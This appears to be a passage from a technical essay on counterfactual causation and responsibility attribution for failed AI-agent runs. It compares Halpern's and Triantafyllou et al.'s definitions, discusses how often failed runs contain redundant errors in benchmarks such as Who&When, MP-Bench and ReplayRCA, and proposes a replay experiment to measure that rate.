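Changing P1 alone does not save the victim, because the assassin would then use his second chance. The victim survives only if P2 is also set to 0. The but-for cause is therefore the pair of poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second. Halpern's 2015 definition lets us hold P2 at its actual value of 0 while changing P1, so the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

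Triantafyllou and colleagues prefer Halpern's answer. The but-for test counts the assassin's restraint at the second chance among the causes of death, even though the action that needs preventing is a poisoning that never took place. If he had acted differently at the first chance, he would have faced clean water at the second. They conclude that an action chosen under conditions that the correction changes should be part of the contingency, not the cause.

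The example is awkward for Lee and Bareinboim and for Beckers and Vennekens. Their definitions treat this kind of early preemption as a switch, so under them the poisoning caused the death only if the second attempt might have failed.

### Definition 3.7

The paper uses a standard model in which several agents act over a fixed number of steps, and each agent may see only part of the environment. A run by one agent is the simplest case. At every step, an agent has an information state containing whatever it uses to make its choice, and its action depends on that state and a random draw.

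The paper's first requirement, Counterfactual Eligibility, comes from the assassin example. To show that something is a cause, we imagine a run in which certain actions are different. An action can be part of the cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state at that step of the imagined run as in the actual run.

The second requirement comes from a story in which a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

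The proposed remedy, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, requires that a cause and its contingency together contain no smaller set that would qualify as a cause with its own contingency. The assassin's choice of the wine is a but-for cause by itself, so the requirement rules out the bodyguard's choice as a cause.

Ranking situations by normality does not solve the problem. Given the assassin's intentions, a drink containing both antidote and poison is less normal than what happened. A ranking that excludes that situation also removes the test that showed the assassin's choice to be a cause, so the death is left with no cause.

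Definition 3.7 combines the two requirements. Let X and W be sets of actions, let x′ and w′ be the values to which one sets them, and let I(t) be the agent's information state at step t. X is a cause of the failure under the contingency W = w′ if:

- **AC1.** X and W together form a but-for cause. Setting X to x′ and W to w′ prevents the failure, and changing only some of these actions, to any values, would not.
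- **AC2.** For every action in X, taken at step t, I(t) is the same after these changes as in the actual run.
- **AC3.** For every action in W, taken at step t, I(t) is different after these changes.

In practice, one finds a minimal repair set and sorts its members into cause and contingency. Actions outside the set respond to the changes, with the same random draws as before. In the first example, the repair set contains both of the assassin's choices. He has the same information as before at his first chance, but at his second he would find clean water, so the first poisoning is the cause and the second choice is the contingency.

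### The deletion case under Definition 3.7

The verdicts below follow from Definition 3.7 but do not appear in the paper, which has no example of late preemption.

The agent in the earlier example drops the table whatever it did at step 3. The only minimal repair set is {3, 7}, so both actions must change under AC1. Nothing before step 3 changes, so the information state there is the same and step 3 belongs to the cause. With step 3 changed, an agent that reads its full transcript would see at step 7 that it had not scheduled a job. Its information state at step 7 is therefore different, and step 7 belongs to the contingency under AC3.

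Scheduling the job is therefore the cause of the failure, and dropping the table is not part of the cause. This is the opposite of the Halpern-Pearl result.

Suppose the agent keeps only its most recent steps in context. By step 7, the scheduling command and the system's reply have dropped out, and nothing else the agent sees depends on them. Its information state at step 7 is therefore the same whether or not it scheduled the job. Steps 3 and 7 both satisfy AC2, and together they form the cause.

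| Run | Agent reads its full transcript | First error has left the context without trace |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion case | scheduling the job | both errors together |
| Deletion case, order swapped | dropping the table | both errors together |
| Report case | wrong currency | both errors together |

The first column follows a general rule. The earliest action in a minimal repair set must change its value, or the set would not be minimal. An agent with a full transcript sees that change at every later step, so all the other actions in the set belong to the contingency. For such an agent, Definition 3.7 always returns a single action, the earliest in a repair set. The definition gets the swapped deletion case right only because the drop command came first, and it violates Lewis's rule of equal treatment in the report case.

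It is hard to accept that the cause of a table's loss depends on how much the agent remembered. Two agents could then issue identical commands to identical databases, and we would reach different verdicts about what caused the loss because one agent had a shorter context.

AC2 and AC3 test whether the agent's information would have changed, but the assassin example is persuasive because he would have acted differently. One could remove this mismatch by treating two information states as the same whenever the agent would act the same way in both. That does not change the verdict on the assassin, and it makes steps 3 and 7 joint causes in the deletion case, whatever the agent remembers. The paper describes information states as the information an agent uses in deciding, which could be read this way. But small changes of wording usually shift a language model's probabilities a little, so someone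 would have to decide how large a shift counts as a change.

Even this repair does not single out step 7, because that requires using the fact that the scheduled job deleted nothing, and the paper's definitions allow only actions as causes and contingencies. The same restriction applies to its version of Halpern's 2015 definition, although Halpern's original allows any variable to be held at its actual value. Without D10, the two errors form a joint cause, and late preemption again looks like overdetermination.

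Adding the environment's state to the permitted contingencies would not be enough if each state were a single variable. The table was missing in every state after step 7, so holding any of those states at its actual value would reproduce the failure. The modeller would have to give "the job deleted the table" its own variable, separate from the rest of the state.

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), a follow-up, opens with the Suzy and Billy example but keeps the restriction to actions. If neither child responds to the other, the paper's definition makes the two throws a joint cause and gives each child responsibility 1/2, just as if the rocks had hit at the same time.

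### When a response is partly a matter of chance

In most real cases, the second error will be partly prompted by the first and partly independent of it. Suppose that seeing the scheduled job raised the probability of the drop command from 0.2 to 0.4. To say what would have happened without the job, we need a rule for reusing the random draw that led to the command.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use a rule called the Gumbel-Max model in their experiment. Each option gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the agent takes the option with the highest score. The imagined run keeps the random numbers and changes only the probabilities. With two options, half of the draws that produced the command at probability 0.4 would still produce it at 0.2 (0.2 / 0.4).

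In those cases the repair set is {3, 7}, with step 3 as the cause and step 7 as the contingency. In the other half, correcting step 3 also removes the drop command, so step 3 is a but-for cause. Either way, Definition 3.7 selects step 3 if the agent reads its full transcript. A reader cannot tell from the log which half a run belongs to. A different rule for reusing the draw could change the proportions.

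### A card game with 12 decisions

Triantafyllou and colleagues ran simulations in 2022 to see how often the definitions disagree, using a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, each player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins the value of that round's prize card. The two players under study followed simple fixed rules based on their remaining cards, the current prize and whether their team was ahead. Their opponents played partly at random.

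For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the studied team lost or drew. They searched these games for every cause involving at most four actions, counting those in the contingency. One five-round draw produced 19 combinations of cause, alternative actions and contingency.

With N = 6, the two players made 12 decisions per game:

- Under Halpern's definition, at least two of the 12 actions violated Counterfactual Eligibility in at least half of the games.
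- Under the but-for definition, at least three did.
- Halpern's definition also produced four or more causes that violated minimality in most games, out of at least 13 causes in total.

In the most affected game, correcting the violations changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. With Chockler and Halpern's measure, correcting for minimality changed the result in only one of the 250 games.

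The experiment shows that the definitions often disagree when actions respond to one another. It does not show which definition is right, because it counts violations of requirements that the same paper introduced. The players were simple programs with small information states. A language-model agent with a full transcript would have a different information state after any change, so its later actions would move into the contingency even more often.

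### A disposition to err again

The assassin example raises a separate question about responsibility. In the paper's version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, an agent's responsibility is:

number of its actions in the cause / number of actions in the cause and contingency together

If several causes qualify, the agent's responsibility is the highest value among them. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only at the first chance has responsibility 1, since changing one action saves the victim. If the assassin would have tried again, the responsibility is 1/2, because saving the victim requires changing two actions.

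Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent should not be able to reduce its responsibility by adopting a policy that would make more mistakes. Their own measure leaves the agent's contingency actions out of the denominator, so both assassins score 1. It then takes a weighted average over all the causes and contingencies found.

The principle is sound, and the problem comes from counting every action in the contingency. Chockler and Halpern's original measure counts only variables moved away from their actual values. The second assassin did not poison the water at his second chance, and the contingency does not change that, so the original measure also gives him 1.

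The revised measure compares agents, so it is of little use for a run with only one. Once the agent's own contingency actions are removed, the numerator and denominator are equal, and the agent's responsibility is always 1. This at least means the agent can't excuse the scheduled job on the grounds that it was going to drop the table anyway.

Using Definition 3.7 to rank steps creates the opposite incentive. If an agent with a full transcript has already made one fatal error, the definition assigns it no responsibility for a second. A developer who trained the agent on these verdicts would therefore penalise the job and ignore the drop command.

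Another approach does not depend on dispositions. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) holds an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) interprets "could have done otherwise" in the same way. Each assassin could have left the water alone both times, so both are responsible, whatever they were inclined to do next.

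For a single agent, the idea also suggests comparing steps by finding the action that removed the agent's last winning strategy. Like CHIEF's rule about the point of no return, this test selects neither error in the report case, and it selects step 7 in the deletion case. A value curve selects step 3 in the deletion case because it measures what the agent was likely to do, not what it could have done.

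### Treating actions as events, whatever prompted them

Halpern's 2015 definition treats an action like any other event, so one may hold it at its actual value without asking whether the agent would still have chosen it. This is attractive for an agent's commands because the database responds to a drop command in the same way whether or not an earlier mistake prompted it. Moving the command into a contingency hides the event that removed the table.

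Halpern acknowledges that the approach can mislead. In one of his examples, a bodyguard adds an antidote to a victim's coffee, and an assassin then poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival because the poison would have killed the victim without it, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. Similarly, an agent might delete a table only because it has just made a backup, and then restore the table from that backup. The backup would count as a cause of the data's survival, although the agent would not have deleted the table without it.

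Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by normality. A situation in which the assassin adds poison when there is no antidote contradicts the story, so Halpern does not allow it as a test for causes. Both camps therefore agree that holding a prompted action fixed sometimes gives the wrong answer. Halpern has to justify the ranking each time he excludes a situation, whereas Definition 3.7 applies one rule to every case, and in the deletion case that rule discards the command that did the damage.

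Later work has not settled on the information-state test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) adopts Halpern's 2015 conditions for agents with given policies without adding this test. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024), which covers systems that break timing rules, gives an example where a but-for cause consists of the same action taken twice. Its definition of an actual cause keeps only the first action, because a contingency can cancel the effect of the second by moving the component to the location it reached in the original run. This argument does not depend on what the component knew when it acted.

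*Causal Agent Replay*, which lets the agent choose its later actions again, is closer to the view that responses matter. It claims that the step where an agent executes a harmful action is usually not the step where it decided on that action. That may well be true of many agent failures, but in the original deletion case the agent decided on the drop command independently of the job.

### How much of an effect passes through later choices

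One can also measure how much of the earlier action's effect passes through the later action without deciding whether the later action counts. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of changing one action into a part that passes through later decisions and a part that passes through the environment.

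Their main example is a simulation in which a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis and the treatment fails. They estimate that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. About 46% of the override's effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should receive 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it.

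The division works as follows, with each effect measured as a change in the probability of success:

total effect = effect through later decisions − reverse effect through the environment

For the first term, one keeps the original action but sets all later decisions to what they would have been after the correction. For the second, one keeps those later decisions and measures the effect of switching the environment back from the corrected action to the original.

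In the deletion case, suppose again that the job entirely prompted the drop command. Correcting step 3 then turns failure into success, so the total effect is 1.

If only the later decision changes, the job still deletes the table, so the effect through later decisions is 0. Restoring the job after both changes lowers success from 1 to 0, so the reverse effect is −1. The formula therefore attributes the whole effect to the environment.

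Starting with the environment gives the opposite answer. If the job disappears but the agent still drops the table, the run still fails, so the whole effect passes through the agent's later decision. Removing only one route to failure doesn't prevent it, so the order of the calculation determines which route the effect is attributed to.

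## How often failed runs contain redundant errors

The choice between accounts of causation matters to a developer only if redundant errors occur. A direct count would identify, among runs that failed naturally, those in which two errors were each sufficient for the failure. There may be no such count yet, and none of the studies closest to the question reports one. Li and colleagues planted the overdetermined failures on which they tested GCJR.

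To count how often failed runs contain redundant errors, researchers would have to restore failed runs partway through, correct their errors separately and together, and compare the outcomes. Few have used the tools this requires. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify the methods of 41 papers on agent failure. One coder found one paper that restored a working mid-run state and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

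### Runs with several mistakes

Failed runs contain enough mistakes for redundancy to be possible. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software issues, worked in a terminal or analysed biological data. In the software and terminal runs, every step is labelled correct or incorrect. Runs with at least one incorrect step had an average of about 7.5 incorrect steps in the terminal set and 2.8 in the software set.

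Many of these mistakes follow from earlier ones. In software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. A language model sorted the mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier errors. Applying its shares of fresh errors to each type of mistake gives about 3,150 fresh errors in 1,088 runs, or nearly three per run.

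However, a fresh error isn't necessarily sufficient for failure, since agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The labels are therefore consistent with many redundant errors, but they don't establish that any occurred.

To estimate roughly how often failed runs contain redundant errors, suppose each risky step has a 2% chance of a fatal error, the errors are independent, and the agent never recovers from one.

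| Risky steps | Runs that fail | Failed runs with two or more fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 42% |
| 100 | 87% | 69% |

If the chance of an error at each step falls to 1%, the share for 50-step runs drops from 42% to 23%. These figures are not estimates for real agents, because real agents recover from errors and one error often leads to another. But they suggest that redundancy should be more common in long tasks and less common among reliable agents, and that no single rate will apply everywhere.

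Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORRECT*, describe runs with multiple errors as "uncommon" in practice, but give no count. Their method helps a language model find the decisive error in a new failure by showing it descriptions of similar past failures. They make the remark while discussing cases where the method chooses a later error than the human annotators did. In their example, the annotators blamed step 4, where a web-browsing agent failed to find a volume mentioned in a paper. The method chose step 12, where the agent stayed on a page of search results instead of opening the page it needed.

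These two errors may not have been redundant. If finding the volume at step 4 would have made the later search unnecessary, correcting step 4 alone would have been enough to prevent the failure. The word "uncommon" is also hard to reconcile with several mistakes per run, unless it refers only to runs with two errors that could each be taken for the decisive one.

### Failures with no decisive mistake

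Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in 588 runs, about 43% of all failures. The share was 50% for software, 43% for terminal work and 28% for science. A single correction might still have helped in some of these runs, so the figure may not measure redundancy.

Annotators marked the earliest error in each run, defined as a step that committed the agent to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had and that led away from any path to a solution. They did not test whether correcting that step would have rescued the run. In the deletion case, they would presumably have marked step 3, and the run would not have been among the 588.

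The annotators marked no step as wrong in the 588 runs, which Rahman and colleagues describe as failures that build up gradually. Some of these runs could still have had redundant causes, because under these rules an action that was reasonable on the evidence but fatal to the run does not count as an error. Redundant errors in the ordinary sense would be among the other 57% of failures, in each of which the annotators marked one first mistake. The paper acknowledges that marking a single step simplifies failures with several causes.

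### Disagreement among annotators

Another possible sign of redundancy is that experts disagree about which step to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) presents MP-Bench, a dataset of 289 logs from multi-agent systems. Three experts independently read every log. They could mark any number of steps as leading to the failure, and for each one they wrote what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

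Of the marked steps, all three experts marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between experts reached about 60%.

In and colleagues attribute this to different ideas of what a correct run looks like. One expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts one that starts by writing code. These differences have nothing to do with redundancy. Redundant errors should cause little disagreement in MP-Bench, because an expert who notices both can mark both. In the report case, all three experts would ideally mark both steps.

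Disagreement would be more informative in Who&When, where annotators had to settle on one step. Yu and colleagues put the disagreement there at more than 50%. Annotators might well disagree because a run contains two equally serious errors, or because one of them overlooked something in a long log.

Logs with two unanimously marked steps would be good places to look for redundant errors. The marks alone can't confirm redundancy, since the two steps could also be joint causes, or one could be a consequence of the other. The experts' descriptions of the ideal actions are more useful, because they could be used as corrections in a replay.

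### Five failures that no single action repaired

*ReplayRCA* comes closest to testing for redundancy. Its agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop. In the benchmark's after-the-fact track, 13 models each read 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action for each run, at a step of their choice. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action at the same step. A model's score is the difference between the two success rates.

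The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points. For 5 of the 62 runs, or 8%, no model's replacement led to success in any continuation. Two redundant errors could produce this result, but there are several other explanations:

- The models may have missed a correction that would have worked. Each answered only once per run, and when GPT-6 Luna answered a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of runs. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, which cost Claude Haiku 5.5 about 15 points.
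- The agent may have failed again for a new reason. The agents were small models, and the benchmark kept only failures that they tended to repeat.
- One action may not have been enough to correct one misunderstanding. The protocol removes free text from the replacement, so a model cannot explain to the agent what it got wrong.
- The agent may have misread an image. In 33 of the runs, some of the information was in pictures such as photographed forms with handwriting.

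The figure could also miss redundant errors, because an agent that chooses its later actions again may not repeat the second error. Of the 792 valid answers, 419 made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order. Reading a policy in time could prevent several wrong refunds at once, even if each one alone would have failed the run.

So 8% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate of redundancy. With only 62 runs, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 3% to 18%. The runs are also not typical failures. Of the agents' 792 first attempts, 124 ended in a clean failure. Only 78 of those failures recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts, and 62 of the 78 also met a further requirement that the agent rarely recover when restarted.

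Failures this persistent may become rarer as agents improve. A stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, made 210 attempts at similar tasks, and only three of its failures recurred often enough to qualify. In each of those three cases, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time when restarted.

### How benchmarks conceal redundant errors

Some benchmarks rule out redundant errors by design. Yu and colleagues created more than 2,000 failed runs from successful ones. They matched each successful run with a similar failure that people had labelled, then had GPT-5 write a comparable error into one step. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the 12,326 labels in *Who&When Pro* (2026) come from replaying the start of a run exactly and then injecting one error.

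When researchers inject an error into a successful run and the run then fails, the injected error is a but-for cause, since the run succeeded without it. Every failure in a dataset of such runs therefore has a but-for cause, even if failures without one are common in practice. Injection does let researchers know where the error is and produce as many examples as they like. In a test by Yu and colleagues, experts could barely tell injected errors from natural ones. But a dataset of realistic errors can still have an unrealistic number of errors per run.

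Even a run with one injected error can contain two errors that are each sufficient for failure, because the agent may make another mistake afterwards. The label would still name the injected error, because the comparison is with the original successful run. But if one removed the injected error and kept the agent's later actions, the run would still fail.

Training on single labels can build the same assumption into the tools that developers use. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to find the decisive step as Who&When defines it, and they assume that every failed run has one. All other steps in the run serve as examples of what not to choose. Jin and colleagues note that these steps may contain errors too, but the training still teaches the model to give a second sufficient error a low score.

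The position of the labels raises a further doubt. In *ReplayRCA*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that the rule of always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Its accuracy fell to near chance only on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. The rule works badly in OpsWorld, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last.

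Labels on the last step can hide redundant errors. If the agent in the report case writes the document in its final step, only that step passes the but-for test. The dataset would then record an ordinary failure with one decisive error and omit the two earlier redundant errors. Hidden redundancy can't fully explain the 67% to 96%, since last-step labels would also be common in short runs where the agent gives a wrong answer.

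### What a replay has to reproduce

Measuring redundancy requires a replay that behaves like the original run until someone changes it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring saved snapshots produces such a replay. They took 24 states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. They restored each state several times and compared what followed with the live run.

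The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the stream of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers also restored that position, every copy matched the live run.

Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem. Comparing final results would not have revealed it either, because the final grade never differed. The experiment did not use a language model, so it does not show how much such differences affect an agent's decisions.

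A similar omission could lead a developer to miss a redundant error. Suppose the scheduled job in the deletion case occasionally fails by chance. The developer removes the drop command and replays the run, and this time the job fails. The table survives, so the drop command looks like a but-for cause, and the developer concludes that there was only one sufficient error.

The agent's randomness is a separate problem, because a restarted agent sometimes succeeds without any correction. In *ReplayRCA*, agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when they restarted from a random step with their original action, but only 3.5% of the time when they restarted from just before their first irreversible action. The benchmark's paper also cites Luan and colleagues (2026), who found that unguided reruns repaired 6.90% of the failures in another dataset.

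Because these rates vary so much, each correction needs its own control, which restarts the agent from the same step with the original action. For example, in one run in *ReplayRCA*, seven models rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, compared with two in five with the original refund.

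### An experiment to measure the rate

OpsWorld would suit a direct measurement. Its tools are deterministic, its authors have verified that they can restore earlier states, and its checker compares every refund, cancellation, stock movement and required email with the expected result. A study should sample failed runs at random, not just those that the agent tends to repeat.

An easy first step would be to count the runs that break at least two of the checker's requirements, since breaking one is enough to fail. This count would include some runs with a single error, because one misread policy can lead to two wrong refunds. It would also miss most cases of late preemption. In the deletion case, for example, the checker would detect only the missing table.

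A proper test requires replaying the runs. Annotators or models would first list the likely errors in each run and a correct action for each. For each pair of errors, researchers would then replay the run with neither corrected, with each corrected alone, and with both corrected. At first, they would hold all other actions fixed.

| Neither corrected | First only | Second only | Both | Interpretation |
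|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails | succeeds | redundant errors |
| fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | joint causes |
| fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds | only the first error mattered |
| fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds | only the second error mattered |
| fails | fails | fails | fails | another error, or a poor correction |

Holding everything else fixed does not work for a task that ends with a written answer, because the old answer would stay wrong whichever earlier errors the researchers corrected. Instead, they could force the agent to repeat only the error they were not correcting and let it redo the rest.

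They would then repeat the replays and let the agent choose all its later actions afresh. When testing both corrections, they would apply the second only if the agent repeated the second error. Each version would need several continuations and a control from the same step.

The two sets of replays measure different things. The deletion case counts as redundant when later actions are held fixed. But when the less consistent agent described earlier can choose its later actions again, it succeeds 60% of the time after a correction at step 3. That figure would be higher if the scheduled job had prompted the drop command. To measure how much the second error depended on the first, the researchers could restart the agent just before step 7, with and without the scheduled job, and compare how often it drops the table.

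The number of replays would be manageable. If about 10% of failed runs contained redundant errors, measuring the rate to within three percentage points would take about 400 failed runs. With three candidate errors per run, there are three pairs to test. Holding later actions fixed would take seven replays per run, none of which requires a language model. Letting the agent choose its later actions again would take 45 per run, assuming five continuations for each control, each single correction and each pair. The total would be 20,800 replays, about a third more than the 15,576 restarts that Shen and colleagues used to measure their first agent's value curves.

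The resulting rate would probably be too low, because it would exclude errors that nobody had listed. A run with three redundant errors would fall in the last row of the table, since correcting any two would leave the third. To distinguish late preemption from overdetermination, the researchers would also have to record how each process unfolded, including whether the scheduled job found a table to delete.
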